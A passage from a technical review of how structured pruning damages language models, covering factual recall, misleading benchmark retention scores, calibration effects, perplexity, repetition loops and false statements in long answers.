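None of these studies directly measures demotion for facts that a structurally pruned model has to recall from its weights. Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues came close in an early study, *The Cost of Compression* (2023). They pruned BERT and similar models, which fill in missing words instead of writing text, and tested them with LAMA, a set of sentences with a word missing, such as the object of a factual statement. Accuracy held up fairly well until they had removed 30% of the weights and fell rapidly beyond 50%. Most of this pruning was unstructured, but they also tried structured pruning of the final layer, which did more damage there than unstructured pruning. They counted only whether the right word ranked first, so their figures don't distinguish a right word that fell to second place from one that fell out of the top thousand.

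Sampling would not settle the question either. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three unpruned models on closed-book questions and found that their internal computations separated right answers from wrong ones better than their output probabilities did, by 40% on average. For some questions, the internal signal ranked the right answer above every wrong one, yet the model never wrote it in 1,000 samples. An answer that never reappears after pruning may therefore still be in the model, and one that does reappear may be a lucky guess.

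A direct test would take closed-book questions that the original model answers correctly and measure the probability of the full correct answer before and after removing layers or channels. It would also need a control, such as a model of the same size that was never trained on the facts, to show how often the correct answer ranks highly just because it is plausible.

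## How benchmark scores hide the damage

Most studies judge a pruned model by a handful of standard scores, which can stay close to the original's while the answers users see get much worse. For example, one of Nvidia's half-size versions of Llama-3.1-8B matches the original on MMLU but solves fewer than half as many school maths problems.

### A retention score, worked through

That model appears in UniComp, in which von Rad and colleagues tested seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets. They summarise each ability as an average retention:

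$$S = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i^{\text{compressed}}}{s_i^{\text{original}}}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the accuracy on test $i$, and 100 means no loss. Every test counts equally, whatever its difficulty or number of options. The knowledge score averages five multiple-choice tests: MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science), and PIQA (everyday physical common sense). The reasoning score averages GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options each).

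Von Rad and colleagues use the label "pruning" for SparseGPT and Wanda, which are unstructured or semi-structured methods. They list the structurally pruned models, Minitron-Depth and Minitron-Width, under distillation because Nvidia retrained them by distillation after pruning. Minitron-Depth was made by removing the later half of the layers, and Minitron-Width by keeping all the layers but making them narrower.

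| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Minitron-Depth | Minitron-Width | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.38% | 60.87% | 58.00% | 25% |
| GSM8K | 76.80% | 29.95% | 51.63% | about 0% |
| MATH-500 | 30.20% | 5.60% | 12.40% | about 0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.33% | 27.78% | 25.25% | 25% |
| Knowledge retention | 100 | 92.25 | 95.12 | |
| Reasoning retention | 100 | 46.96 | 61.35 | |
| Truthfulness retention | 100 | 71.45 | 54.34 | |

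Minitron-Depth's MMLU score is within sampling error of the original model's, and it keeps 98.6% of the original's margin over random guessing. On GSM8K, however, it solves about 395 of the 1,319 problems, against 1,013 for the original. GSM8K requires the model to write a whole solution rather than just favour the right option, as on MMLU.

The published reasoning score of 46.96 is an average of three very different results:

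$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{29.95}{76.80}+\frac{5.60}{30.20}+\frac{27.78}{33.33}\right) = \frac{39.0\% + 18.5\% + 83.3\%}{3} \approx 47\%.$$

More than half of the total comes from GPQA, where guessing alone would give a retention of 75%. Without GPQA, the average is 28.8%. Correcting for guessing instead, as in the earlier section on recall, gives GPQA a retention of

$$\frac{27.78-25}{33.33-25} = 33\%,$$

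and the three tests then average about 30%.

Leaving GPQA out is better because the corrected figure is very uncertain. The original model answered 66 of the 198 questions correctly and the pruned model answered 55, while guessing would get about 50. The 95% interval for the pruned model's accuracy runs from 22.0% to 34.4%, which includes both the guessing score and the original model's score, so the test can't show whether the pruned model lost all of the original's advantage over guessing or none of it.

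The same correction lowers Minitron-Depth's knowledge retention from 92% to about 86%. The correction matters much more for badly damaged models. Llama-3.1-8B pruned with Wanda's semi-structured 2:4 pattern solved only 4.4% of GSM8K problems and 3.8% of MATH-500, but its published reasoning retention is 30.7%. Four-fifths of that comes from a GPQA score of 24.57%, slightly below the score expected from random guessing. The model's knowledge retention falls from 61% to about 33% after the correction.

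Guessing sets a minimum score only if the model picks an option. In a side experiment, von Rad and colleagues used unstructured pruning to remove 9.62% of the weights, all from one part of the network, such as the attention layers or the first half of the layers. Reasoning retention fell to between 10 and 21. Guessing on GPQA alone would have brought the average up to 25, so these models must have scored below chance on it, probably because they often failed to write a readable choice. Retention was higher, at 40 to 48, after unstructured pruning of half of all the weights, so it is hard to explain the lower scores as a loss of reasoning.

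An easy test can hide damage that shows up on a harder test of the same kind. Low-Rank Clone is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that is 43% smaller and learned its narrower matrices during distillation. It kept 74% of Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score but only 21% of its MATH-500 score, and its knowledge retention was 92.

Minitron-Width did better than Minitron-Depth at maths and had higher knowledge retention. Its reasoning retention without GPQA was 54%. But it did worse on truthfulness, which here combines tests of misinformation, hallucination and whether the model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. Someone choosing between the two by knowledge and reasoning scores would pick Minitron-Width, which lost almost half of its truthfulness score. This pair is an exception, since truthfulness mostly rose and fell with the other abilities across all 17 combinations of method and model. Retention of safety,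 fairness and privacy had no significant correlation with retained performance.

Von Rad and colleagues suggest that knowledge scores hold up so well partly because researchers usually validate compression methods on MMLU and ARC, and would have abandoned methods that did badly there. The explanation is plausible, but their experiments don't test it.

### Maths problems contain the facts they need

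In one GSM8K problem, Quinn is 30, Jane is three years younger than Quinn, and Trent is five years older than Jane. To work out Trent's age, a model needs to read the sentences and do the sums, but it doesn't need to recall anything about the world beyond the meaning of the words. A good GSM8K score is therefore weak evidence that a pruned model has retained its factual knowledge. *Think Before You Prune* (2025), which applies structured pruning to the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, uses GSM8K and MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths word problems, as its reasoning benchmarks. MathQA has the same limitation as GSM8K.

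Removing experts, the alternative feed-forward blocks in a mixture-of-experts model, may harm factual recall more than maths. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) compared ordinary and mixture-of-experts models trained from scratch. Scores on tests of world knowledge, such as TriviaQA, depended on the total number of weights, while maths and other reasoning scores depended more on the number of weights used per token. Removing experts mainly lowers the total, so it should reduce the model's factual knowledge while doing little harm to its maths. Song and Zheng found that models with half their experts kept all of their coverage, but they measured this on maths and coding tests, so the models could still have lost many facts.

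Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment on this point in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*. They removed a quarter of the experts from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, without retraining it, and tried several rules for choosing which experts to remove.

| Rule for choosing experts | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | GPQA | MMLU | Perplexity, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
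| None removed | 88.9% | 76.7% | 64.5% | 84.0% | 126.0 |
| REAP | 89.3% | 73.3% | 47.7% | 77.4% | 145.0 |
| Router mass | 83.2% | 46.7% | 56.9% | 80.3% | 83.3 |
| MESA | 92.9% | 63.3% | 65.5% | 79.5% | 107.1 |
| Random | 78.5% | 33.3% | – | – | 41.0 |

REAP scores an expert by how strongly the router selects it and how large its output is. After pruning by this score, the model solved as many GSM8K problems as before and about one fewer of the 30 AIME problems, but it lost 17 points on GPQA, or 42% of its margin above guessing. Testing only maths would have missed this loss. Choosing experts by router mass, the total routing probability each one receives, preserved more of the model's MMLU and GPQA performance, but the model lost nine of its 23 AIME solutions.

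Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trace this to how gpt-oss-20b spreads its tokens. Training strongly pushed the router to use all 32 experts in a layer equally, so each gets about 3.1% of the tokens. An expert might get 3.8% of the tokens in mathematical text and 2.4% in code, but its average share over all text looks like any other expert's. Their method, MESA, therefore measures routing separately for six subject areas and repeatedly raises the scores of the experts that serve whichever area would lose most. It preserved the model's GPQA score, although the model solved four fewer AIME problems.

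This still doesn't clearly show maths holding while recall fell, because GPQA supplies the options and also requires reasoning, and Kapusuzoglu and colleagues ran no closed-book test. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (*Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, 2026) included the closed-book test PopQA when they removed up to half the experts from three models. But their main comparison ranks the pruning methods against each other, so it doesn't show how much any of them reduced recall. Their own method's advantage over the others was smaller on PopQA than on coding and reasoning tests.

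The best example with a real closed-book test uses code instead of maths. Ding and colleagues found that a Llama model cut by 20% with SliceGPT and then retrained kept 89% of its coding score but 37% of its score on PopQA, the closed-book test (see the section on layers and channels).

Pruning can also damage maths before factual recall. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports on unstructured pruning that removed 70% of the individual weights in Qwen3-8B-Base. GSM8K accuracy fell from 87.64% to 28.05%, while closed-book accuracy on Natural Questions declined more gradually. The pruned model still wrote tidy arithmetic but left out a step of the problem. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) concludes that pruning and distillation reduce knowledge more than reasoning, whereas von Rad and colleagues found the opposite in UniComp. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because UniComp's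 knowledge tests supply the answers. Since either ability can fail first, a good score on one does not show that the other is intact.

### Calibrating on the skill being tested

Calibration data can raise a pruned model's benchmark score by steering pruning away from the weights the test needs. Von Rad and colleagues pruned half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with SparseGPT, using its default calibration data, which is general web text. They then repeated the pruning with training questions from GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge as the calibration data. GSM8K accuracy rose from 36.92% to 55.04%, and MATH-500 accuracy rose from 8.40% to 12.00%.

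The calibration questions came from the same sources as three of the tests, so part of the gain may be specific to those kinds of question. But MMLU, which was not in the calibration mix, also rose from 48.33% to 56.94%, so the gain was not entirely specific to them. HellaSwag fell slightly. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same change raised MATH-500 from 43.2% to 59.0% and lowered HellaSwag by four points. Even the improved Llama model had lost more than a quarter of its GSM8K score, and none of these tests measures recall of facts without answer options.

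Salim and colleagues found a much larger effect with structured width pruning in the comparison of book text and maths problems mentioned earlier. They pruned an instruction-tuned Llama model and took the maths problems from GSM8K's own training set. The last column shows their average score for MMLU and ARC.

| Share removed | Calibration text | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU and ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
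| none | – | 72.3% | 76.4% | 54.5% |
| 10% | maths problems | 70.8% | 70.9% | 51.1% |
| 10% | books | 18.7% | 70.2% | 50.5% |
| 30% | maths problems | 50.6% | 54.6% | 39.9% |
| 30% | books | 4.2% | 53.2% | 36.8% |
| 50% | maths problems | 19.6% | 30.9% | 29.5% |
| 50% | books | 1.5% | 28.1% | 28.3% |

At the 10% cut, the model calibrated on maths and the one calibrated on book text score about the same on IFEval, MMLU and ARC, but the first solves almost four times as many maths problems. A paper that calibrated on maths and reported maths scores would show a 2% loss, while the same method at the same size loses 74% when calibrated on book text. Calibrating on maths helps someone who wants a model for school maths. For anyone else, the headline score measures only the skill that the calibration text helped preserve.

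### Which ability fails first

In a separate sweep on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Salim and colleagues removed between 10% and 70% of the model and found that instruction-following failed first. By a 30% cut, the model's IFEval score had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41, and it had largely lost the ability to produce output in a required data format. Accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and common sense fell roughly linearly, with more than half remaining at a 50% cut. Perplexity and other measures of basic language modelling deteriorated last. Salim and colleagues suspect that much of the loss on other tests also comes from failing to respond in the expected form.

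Part of that order comes from guessing. Most of the nine knowledge tests offer four answer options and two offer only two, so guessing would score roughly 30% on average. A model that started at 60% could lose all the knowledge tested and still keep about half its accuracy.

In the table above, the model cut by 30% with maths calibration kept 73% of its raw MMLU and ARC score, 71% of IFEval and 70% of GSM8K, which looks like an even decline. After subtracting 25 points for guessing from the scores before and after pruning, the model kept only 51% on MMLU and ARC, so knowledge fell furthest. IFEval also has a floor, of unknown height, because a damaged model will satisfy some instructions by chance. With book calibration, maths failed long before anything else. The order in which abilities fail therefore depends on the calibration text and the scoring, and instruction-following does not always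 fail first.

Martra seems to contradict Salim and colleagues altogether, since IFEval scores rose in both Llama-3.2 models as their feed-forward blocks narrowed. The 1B model went from 10.4% to a peak of 18.1% with 30% of its channels removed, and the 3B model from 9.4% to 16.5% with 40% removed. But these were the base models described earlier, which had almost no instruction-following ability to lose. An appendix repeats the experiment on the instruction-tuned version of the 1B model:

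| Channels removed | Version | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | base | 31.1% | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| none | instruction-tuned | 45.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |
| 40% | base | 26.9% | 2.1% | 15.2% |
| 40% | instruction-tuned | 26.1% | 1.7% | 14.6% |
| 60% | base | 25.5% | 2.1% | 13.7% |
| 60% | instruction-tuned | 24.6% | 1.9% | 13.7% |

The tuned model lost 60% of its IFEval score at the 40% setting, which agrees with Salim and colleagues. Its score converged with the base model's, which Martra interprets as a sign that pruning removed only what instruction tuning had added and left the base model's ability to follow instructions intact. A simpler explanation is that both models had lost that ability, since a badly damaged model would probably score 14% on IFEval by accident. The two also converged on MMLU, at about the guessing score, and on GSM8K, at about 2%, where neither had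 any ability left to preserve.

The rise on MuSR has the same problem. MuSR tests multi-step reasoning, which Martra also counts among the robust abilities. Its questions offer two to five options, so guessing gets about a third right. The unpruned base models scored 34% and 36%.

### A truthfulness score that rises with damage

Martra's rising scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, came from the version called MC2. It gives the model several true and several false answers and measures how much of its probability goes to the true ones:

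$$\mathrm{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{\text{true}} p}{\sum_{\text{true}} p + \sum_{\text{false}} p}.$$

Suppose a question has two true answers and three false ones, one of which is a common misconception. A capable model has read the misconception many times, so it puts 60% of its probability on that answer, 15% on the other two false answers together and 25% on the two true ones. Its MC2 score, the share of probability on the true answers, is 25%. If pruning damages the model so badly that it can't distinguish between the five answers, it puts 20% on each and its score rises to 40%.

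TruthfulQA's stricter MC1 score counts a question as right only if the model gives the one correct answer more probability than any false one, so spreading probability evenly doesn't reliably help. In Martra's 3B model, MC2 rose from 39.2% to 45.7% as MMLU fell to the level of random guessing, while MC1 fell from 25.0% to 23.9%. Across the seven sizes of that model, MC2 and MMLU had a correlation of −0.86.

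A steady MC2 score can also hide damage. The instruction-tuned 1B model scored 43.8% before pruning and 44.4% after losing 60% of its channels, although by then its MMLU accuracy was at chance level and it solved almost no maths problems.

### Why perplexity gives so little warning

Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens carry no factual information. Suppose one token in a hundred is a name or date to which the original model gave a probability of 50%, and pruning lowers that to 5% but changes nothing else. The average log loss rises by $\ln(10)/100 \approx 0.023$, which raises perplexity from 6.00 to 6.14. Almost any reader of a results table would conclude that the pruning was harmless, although the model would now rarely produce those facts under greedy decoding.

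Because the test text is already written, perplexity also can't register errors that build up in the model's own answers.

UniComp's results for unstructured pruning of half the weights show that perplexity only weakly tracks what a model can do. SparseGPT raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity from 5.61 to 7.73 and halved its GSM8K score. Qwen3-32B had a better perplexity after pruning with SparseGPT than with Wanda, 7.91 against 8.69, but the SparseGPT model solved only 0.84% of GSM8K, while the Wanda model solved 72.55%, slightly more than the original. The SparseGPT model's low score may come from the way it formatted its answers, but perplexity did not reveal the failure, whatever the cause.

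Perplexity was a misleading measure of damage in gpt-oss-20b. Removing a quarter of the experts at random cut perplexity from 126 to 41, the best of any version, but also produced the worst GSM8K and AIME scores. The version pruned with REAP had the worst perplexity but kept its maths performance. Lower perplexity should go with higher accuracy, but the correlation between perplexity and GSM8K accuracy was +0.70, though with only five versions it was not statistically significant. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues think that removing experts concentrates the router's choices on the remaining ones, which can help the model predict the next token while disrupting longer reasoning. In Mixtral-8x7B, whose router has clearer preferences, perplexity and accuracy got worse together.

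A large rise in perplexity usually means serious damage. Martra's models, for example, collapsed on WikiText and on nearly everything else. But a small rise, or even a fall, does not show that the model is unharmed.

### What a test set would need

To detect lost facts, a test set would have to ask each question without help, with answer options, and with a passage that contains the answer. Wen and colleagues asked the same questions in written and multiple-choice form. The test set should use only questions that the original model answers correctly without help, so that every question can reveal a loss. It should also include obscure facts as well as famous ones, because the short texts used for calibration are least likely to cover the obscure ones.

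The test set would also have to be large. With GPQA's 198 questions, a score near 30% has a margin of error of about six points. Narrowing that to one point takes about 8,000 questions, roughly the size of the closed-book TriviaQA set that Jin and colleagues used. The test set should also include maths and code, since a pruned model can lose these skills while still recalling facts. At least one of the tested skills, however, should be absent from the calibration text.

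The unpruned model should be one that people would use, which for a chatbot means an instruction-tuned model. Evaluations should count wrong answers and unreadable ones separately, because a pruned model that still stores a fact, such as a date, but can't state it clearly needs a different repair from one that has lost the fact.

Finally, the results should include the lowest retention next to the average. For Minitron-Depth, that would put 19% for MATH-500 beside 92 for knowledge.

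## Repetition, coherence and accuracy in long outputs

A pruned model can do well on tests that need only a few words and still fail at writing a page, because some failures develop only in longer outputs. The model may repeat the same words in a loop, continue past a good answer, or lose track of what it wrote earlier, for instance when writing a program, by using a variable it never defined. Each additional statement may also be false, so false claims can accumulate even in text that reads smoothly.

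### Measuring a loop

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, give a detailed account of why pruned models loop. In their example, a model continuing a text about a burial ground writes "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" again and again. To count such outputs they use coverage, the share of the text that one repeated pattern takes up. If a pattern $r$ is $N$ tokens long and the output $s$ has $T$ tokens, then

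$$\mathrm{Coverage}(r,s) = \frac{N \times (\text{number of times } r \text{ occurs in } s)}{T}.$$

If a ten-token sentence occurs 12 times in a 200-token output, its coverage is 120/200, or 0.6. An output's score is the coverage of its dominant pattern, and the output counts as looping if the score reaches a fixed threshold, which was 0.3 in the main experiments. To find the pattern, the program tries lengths from 4 to 16 tokens and picks the pattern that recurs most often. It then uses the usual distance between copies to reconstruct the whole repeated passage.

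Lee and colleagues gave Llama models the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and had them write 200 more, using both greedy decoding and top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. They had first fine-tuned the pruned models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers.

| Model | Looping outputs, sampling | Looping outputs, greedy decoding |
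|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Width-pruned, then fine-tuned | 12.4% | 63.1% |
| Depth-pruned, then fine-tuned | 15.4% | 63.7% |

The pruned models looped more than twice as often as the unpruned model under both decoding rules. Whether the pruning reduced depth or width mattered much less than the decoding rule. Some of the increase may come from the fine-tuning, because the comparison doesn't include an unpruned model trained on Alpaca.

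Continuing a Wikipedia article also gives a model more opportunity to loop than answering a question, because the text has no natural end. In a later experiment, Lee and colleagues cut the width of Llama-3.1-8B by 25%, retrained it by ordinary distillation and had it generate 100 tokens. It looped in 7.3% of its Wikipedia continuations, while the instruction-tuned version, after the same treatment, looped in 2.0% of its replies to instructions. Rates also vary widely between models. Llama-2-13B looped in 1.1% of its continuations after the same 25% cut, and Llama-3.2-3B looped in 10.6% after losing seven layers.

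Perplexity is a poor guide here too. The training methods that Lee and colleagues propose cut looping sharply while perplexity got slightly worse.

### Entering a loop and staying in it

Lee and colleagues separate the chance that an output enters a loop at all from the chance that it stays there.

A test on the unpruned model suggests that whether a text enters a loop often depends on very few tokens. The model generated 1,000 texts. In each one that looped, the first two tokens of the repetition were replaced with alternatives from the model's two most probable candidates, and the model rewrote the text from there. The share of texts that looped fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding.

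The greedy result is more convincing because greedy decoding would have written the same loop again without the two new tokens. They therefore account for the whole drop, about 59% of the loops. Sampling draws different tokens each time, so a second attempt would have avoided some loops even with no token replaced. Lee and colleagues didn't repeat the test on a pruned model, whose loops may be harder to break. A chatbot also can't use this method as it writes, because a loop's first tokens can't be recognized until the repetition has happened.

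For the chance of staying, suppose the model has just finished the cemetery sentence for the second time. Some of the tokens that top-p sampling could draw next would continue the loop, and others would leave it. Call the total probability of the first group the loop mass, $a$, and that of the second group the escape mass, $e$. The chance of staying in the loop for one more step is

$$\rho = \frac{a}{a+e}.$$

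If "The" has a probability of 80%, "It" 8% and "Visitors" 5%, the top-p set contains all three tokens, because the first two reach only 88%. The chance of staying in the loop is then 80/93, or 86%. If the probability of "The" rises to 92%, it fills the set alone and the chance of staying is 100%. The sampler never draws tokens outside the set, so they can't end the loop, however many there are. Greedy decoding stays in the loop whenever the looping token ranks first, even at a probability of 40%, which would explain why loops are much more common under greedy decoding.

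Repetition also makes further repetition more likely. Lee and colleagues gave a model a text that repeated one sentence many times and recorded the probability of each repeated token. The probabilities rose quickly with each copy, then levelled off near 1.

To combine the two chances, let $R_T$ be the risk that an output of $T$ tokens enters a loop, $\bar\rho$ the highest chance of staying at any point in a loop, and $\ell$ the number of consecutive steps needed for the output to count as looping. Lee and colleagues give the bound

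$$P(\text{the output loops}) \le R_T\,\bar\rho^{\,\ell}.$$

The chance of staying in a loop at each step matters more than the risk of entering one, because the bound raises the staying chance to the power of the run length. Over 50 steps, a staying chance of 0.98 gives 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, and a staying chance of 0.95 gives 0.08. If a fifth of outputs enter a loop, at most about 7% are still looping after 50 steps in the first case and 1.5% in the second. Halving the entry risk would halve the bound, whereas lowering the staying chance from 0.98 to 0.95 reduces it to about a fifth.

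The bound is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting loop rates, and Lee and colleagues don't calculate it for any real model. It counts only the first entry into a loop, although a model that escapes one loop can fall into another. It also uses the highest chance of staying in a loop, $\bar\rho$, which is close to 1 once a sentence has repeated many times. The bound is then roughly the chance of entering a loop at all.

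### How pruning could raise both chances

Pruning could raise the risk of entering a repetition loop by making the model give some probability to tokens that had almost none in the original model. Lee and colleagues call this leakage. Even if leakage is rare, it can affect many outputs. If the sampler draws such a token at one position in 500, about a third of 200-token outputs contain at least one, and any of them could lead the model to start repeating itself. Ordinary distillation does little to prevent leakage, because it weights each token by the original model's probability, which is close to zero for these tokens.

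Pruning could make a model more likely to stay in a repetition loop by removing close competitors to the repeated token. Suppose that, at the end of the cemetery sentence, the original model gives 45% to the token that restarts the sentence and 30% and 20% to two others. Sampling only from these three tokens, the model has a 45/95, or 47%, chance of staying in the loop. If a pruned model can no longer represent such a close choice and gives the first token 85% and the next 7%, the chance when sampling only from those two is 85/92, or 92%.

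Lee and colleagues show that pruned models loop more, but they didn't measure the chance of entering a loop or the chance of staying in one in the same model before and after pruning, so the two-part explanation is an inference. A measurement by Zhang and colleagues suggests that pruning mostly affects how loops begin. They had the original Qwen3-4B score text that its pruned copy had written. The original's average loss was 0.68 on ordinary tokens, a typical probability of about 51%, and 0.00003 on tokens inside long loops, a probability of about 99.997%. The unpruned model would therefore also continue almost any loop that was well under way. If both models are nearly certain to stay in a loop by then, the pruned model's extra loops must come mainly from entering them more often and from failing to leave during the first few repetitions.

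### Worse damage, fewer loops

Zhang and colleagues also measured how looping changes as more layers are removed. They deleted layers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct in order of Block Influence, without retraining, and gave each pruned model the same 192 prompts in maths, code and general writing. With nine of the 36 layers removed, 84% of outputs ended in a loop.

Their detector checks only the last 512 tokens of an answer. For each possible loop length from one to ten tokens, it compares every token with the one that many positions earlier. It reports a loop if at least 90% of the last 32 comparisons match and the repeating stretch covers at least three cycles, at least 64 tokens, and at least either 128 tokens or 30% of the window. Because the repetition must continue to the end of the answer, a table or a refrain in the middle of a good answer doesn't trigger it. The detector misses loops longer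 than ten tokens, such as a repeated long sentence or paragraph, so the true share may have been higher than 84%.

The loop rate rose steadily up to about 12 deleted layers and then fell sharply, although the model kept getting worse. At nine deleted layers, the outputs still began recognisably. One started with an instruction to reason step by step and then repeated the word "step" without end. Beyond about 13 layers, the model wrote fragments of words, symbols and code in no order. Such text rarely repeats itself, so the loop rate fell and a standard diversity score, which rises as fewer word pairs recur, improved. With 35 or more layers removed, the model repeated a single token and the loop rate reached 100%.

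A fall in repetition can mean that the model has recovered or that it is too damaged to repeat a phrase, so repetition scores are useful only alongside a check that the text makes sense. Comparing cuts of 9 and 15 layers by loop rate alone, for example, would favor the more damaged model.

### Answers that never end, and answers that end wrong

Many long answers fail because they reach the length limit. Song and Zheng gave models 2,048 tries at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and recorded how each answer ended. Each row of the table covers 61,440 answers.

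| Model | Layers removed | Finished, right | Finished, wrong | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | none | 69.6% | 10.3% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 30% | 0.4% | 6.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40% | 0.01% | 16.4% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50% | 2 answers | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | none | 32.5% | 63.1% | 4.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 25% | none | 0.9% | 99.1% |
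| GLM-4.7-Flash | 50% | none | 5.3% | 94.7% |

After a 30% cut, Qwen3.6 almost never finished its answers. After a 50% cut, it finished nearly half the time, but only two of the 61,440 answers were right, so counting only unfinished answers would misleadingly suggest an improvement. Between the 30% and 60% cuts, the average answer length fell from 7,806 tokens to 1,564, and the share of problems solved within 512 tries fell from 5.6% to zero.

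Song and Zheng then doubled the limit to 16,384 tokens to see whether the unfinished answers had run out of room. This was often the case for the unpruned Qwen3.6, whose accuracy rose from 69.6% to 75.9%. The model with 30% of its experts removed gained even more, from 65.9% to 73.6%. With 30% of the feed-forward channels removed, far fewer answers reached the new limit (15% instead of 42%), but accuracy only rose from 22.2% to 23.5%. With 30% of the layers removed, accuracy stayed at 0.37%, 93% of the answers reached the limit again and the average length almost doubled. Song and Zheng's repetition figures cover only finished answers, so they don't show how many unfinished answers were stuck in loops.

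A common remedy for loops is a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that the model has already used. The penalty can do serious harm even without pruning. When Song and Zheng tested it on the unpruned models, Qwen3.6 scored about 70% on AIME at every setting from 1.00 (no penalty) to 1.15. GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 32.5% to 25.1% at 1.05, and at 1.10 it solved no problems and nearly every answer reached the length limit. The penalty may have done such damage because a maths solution has to reuse the same symbols many times.

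A model that fails to stop doesn't always score lower, as when the Mistral model rambled on after valid answers in the layer-deletion tests by Shrestha and colleagues. A user would still have to read past the extra text, and a company running the model would have to pay to generate it.

### Errors without repetition

Repetitive loops account for some, but not all, of the failures of pruned models on long tasks. For each layer they deleted, Shrestha and colleagues also measured how often four-token sequences recurred within an answer and how similar different answers were. Deleting layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B both increased repetition and ruined the model's task scores, unlike the deletions described earlier that hurt maths but left the text mostly intact.

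Song and Zheng's results also show that repetition does not always indicate error. They counted finished answers in which some sequence of eight words appeared at least three times. Across two maths and two coding tests, the share was 30.2% for the unpruned GLM-4.7-Flash, 41.5% after removing 19% of its layers, and 16.9% after removing half its experts. The measure includes harmless repetition, such as a solution that restates an equation. Among GLM's correct AIME answers, 64.8% contained a sequence repeated this way before pruning and 88.8% after the 19% layer cut.

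Answers from the layer-pruned GLM also shared less wording with one another, even though each contained more repetition. Their variety would therefore be misleading as a sign that the model was working well.

Length is a better predictor of failure. Song and Zheng took problems that the unpruned model solved on every try, split them into two halves by the length of its answers, and then removed 30% of the feed-forward channels. Both halves started at 100% accuracy, so any difference between them appeared only after pruning. The last column below is a rough prediction of the longer half's accuracy from the shorter half's, assuming every token carries the same risk of a fatal error.

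| Model and test | Average answer length, shorter and longer half | Accuracy, shorter half | Accuracy, longer half | Longer half, predicted from length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, HumanEval+ (code) | 137 and 286 tokens | 66.2% | 47.9% | 42% |
| GLM-4.7, HumanEval+ (code) | 105 and 217 tokens | 88.7% | 61.3% | 78% |
| Qwen3.6, Minerva (science and maths) | 464 and 898 tokens | 95.9% | 82.7% | 92% |
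| GLM-4.7, Minerva (science and maths) | 283 and 496 tokens | 82.5% | 58.6% | 71% |

For the first row, the prediction is 0.662 raised to the power 286/137, or 42%. The longer half did worse than the shorter half in all four rows, and in three of them it also did worse than predicted from length alone. Problems with longer answers are probably harder in other ways too, with more steps that depend on each other. The groups are small (only eight problems per half in the last row), and the pruned models' answers may have differed in length from the original models' answers.

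Few of these errors come from answers reaching the length limit. On the harder LiveCodeBench problems that the unpruned Qwen3.6 always solved, accuracy after the same cut was 65.0% for the shorter half and 29.9% for the longer half. Only 2.1% of the answers in the longer half reached the limit, so at least 68% were wrong for some other reason.

Shrestha and colleagues found that pruned models wrote programs with unclosed brackets and undefined variables, and that these errors persisted after fine-tuning. Both errors mean that the model lost track of something over a stretch of text, even if each line looks plausible alone. Invalid code was more common on MBPP+, where the model writes a program from a written description, than on HumanEval+, where the prompt supplies the opening of the function.

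Conversation seems to suffer in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to mark answers to MT-Bench, a set of questions with follow-ups. The width-pruned Qwen3-4B, which could still summarise well before retraining, fell from 6.9 to 2.0 out of 10.

### Counting false statements in a long answer

The standard way to measure factual accuracy in a long text is to split it into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. "Marie Curie was a Polish-born physicist who won two Nobel Prizes" contains at least three. Marking the whole text right or wrong doesn't work because most long texts mix true and false statements. Loop detectors and maths scores don't measure how many false statements a fluent biography contains.

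Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, define the score of an answer $y$ as the share of its atomic facts $A_y$ that a chosen source $C$ supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues asked models for biographies of 183 people and used Wikipedia as the source. Human annotators corrected a list of atomic facts that a language model had drafted, and other annotators checked each one, at a cost of about $4 per biography. An automatic version, in which a language model splits the text into facts and checks each one against retrieved passages, came within 2% of the human scores.

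The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Its biographies averaged about 35 atomic facts, so about 14 in each were unsupported or irrelevant. It scored 80% for the most widely known people and 16% for the least known.

All the models Min and colleagues tested were less accurate later in a text than earlier. One likely reason is that biographies begin with the facts that appear most often in the training data, such as nationality and profession. Another is that early mistakes lead to later ones, since a model that gives someone the wrong profession may then describe a matching career. Both effects should be worse in a pruned model whose recall is weaker, and neither would show up in a test with short answers.

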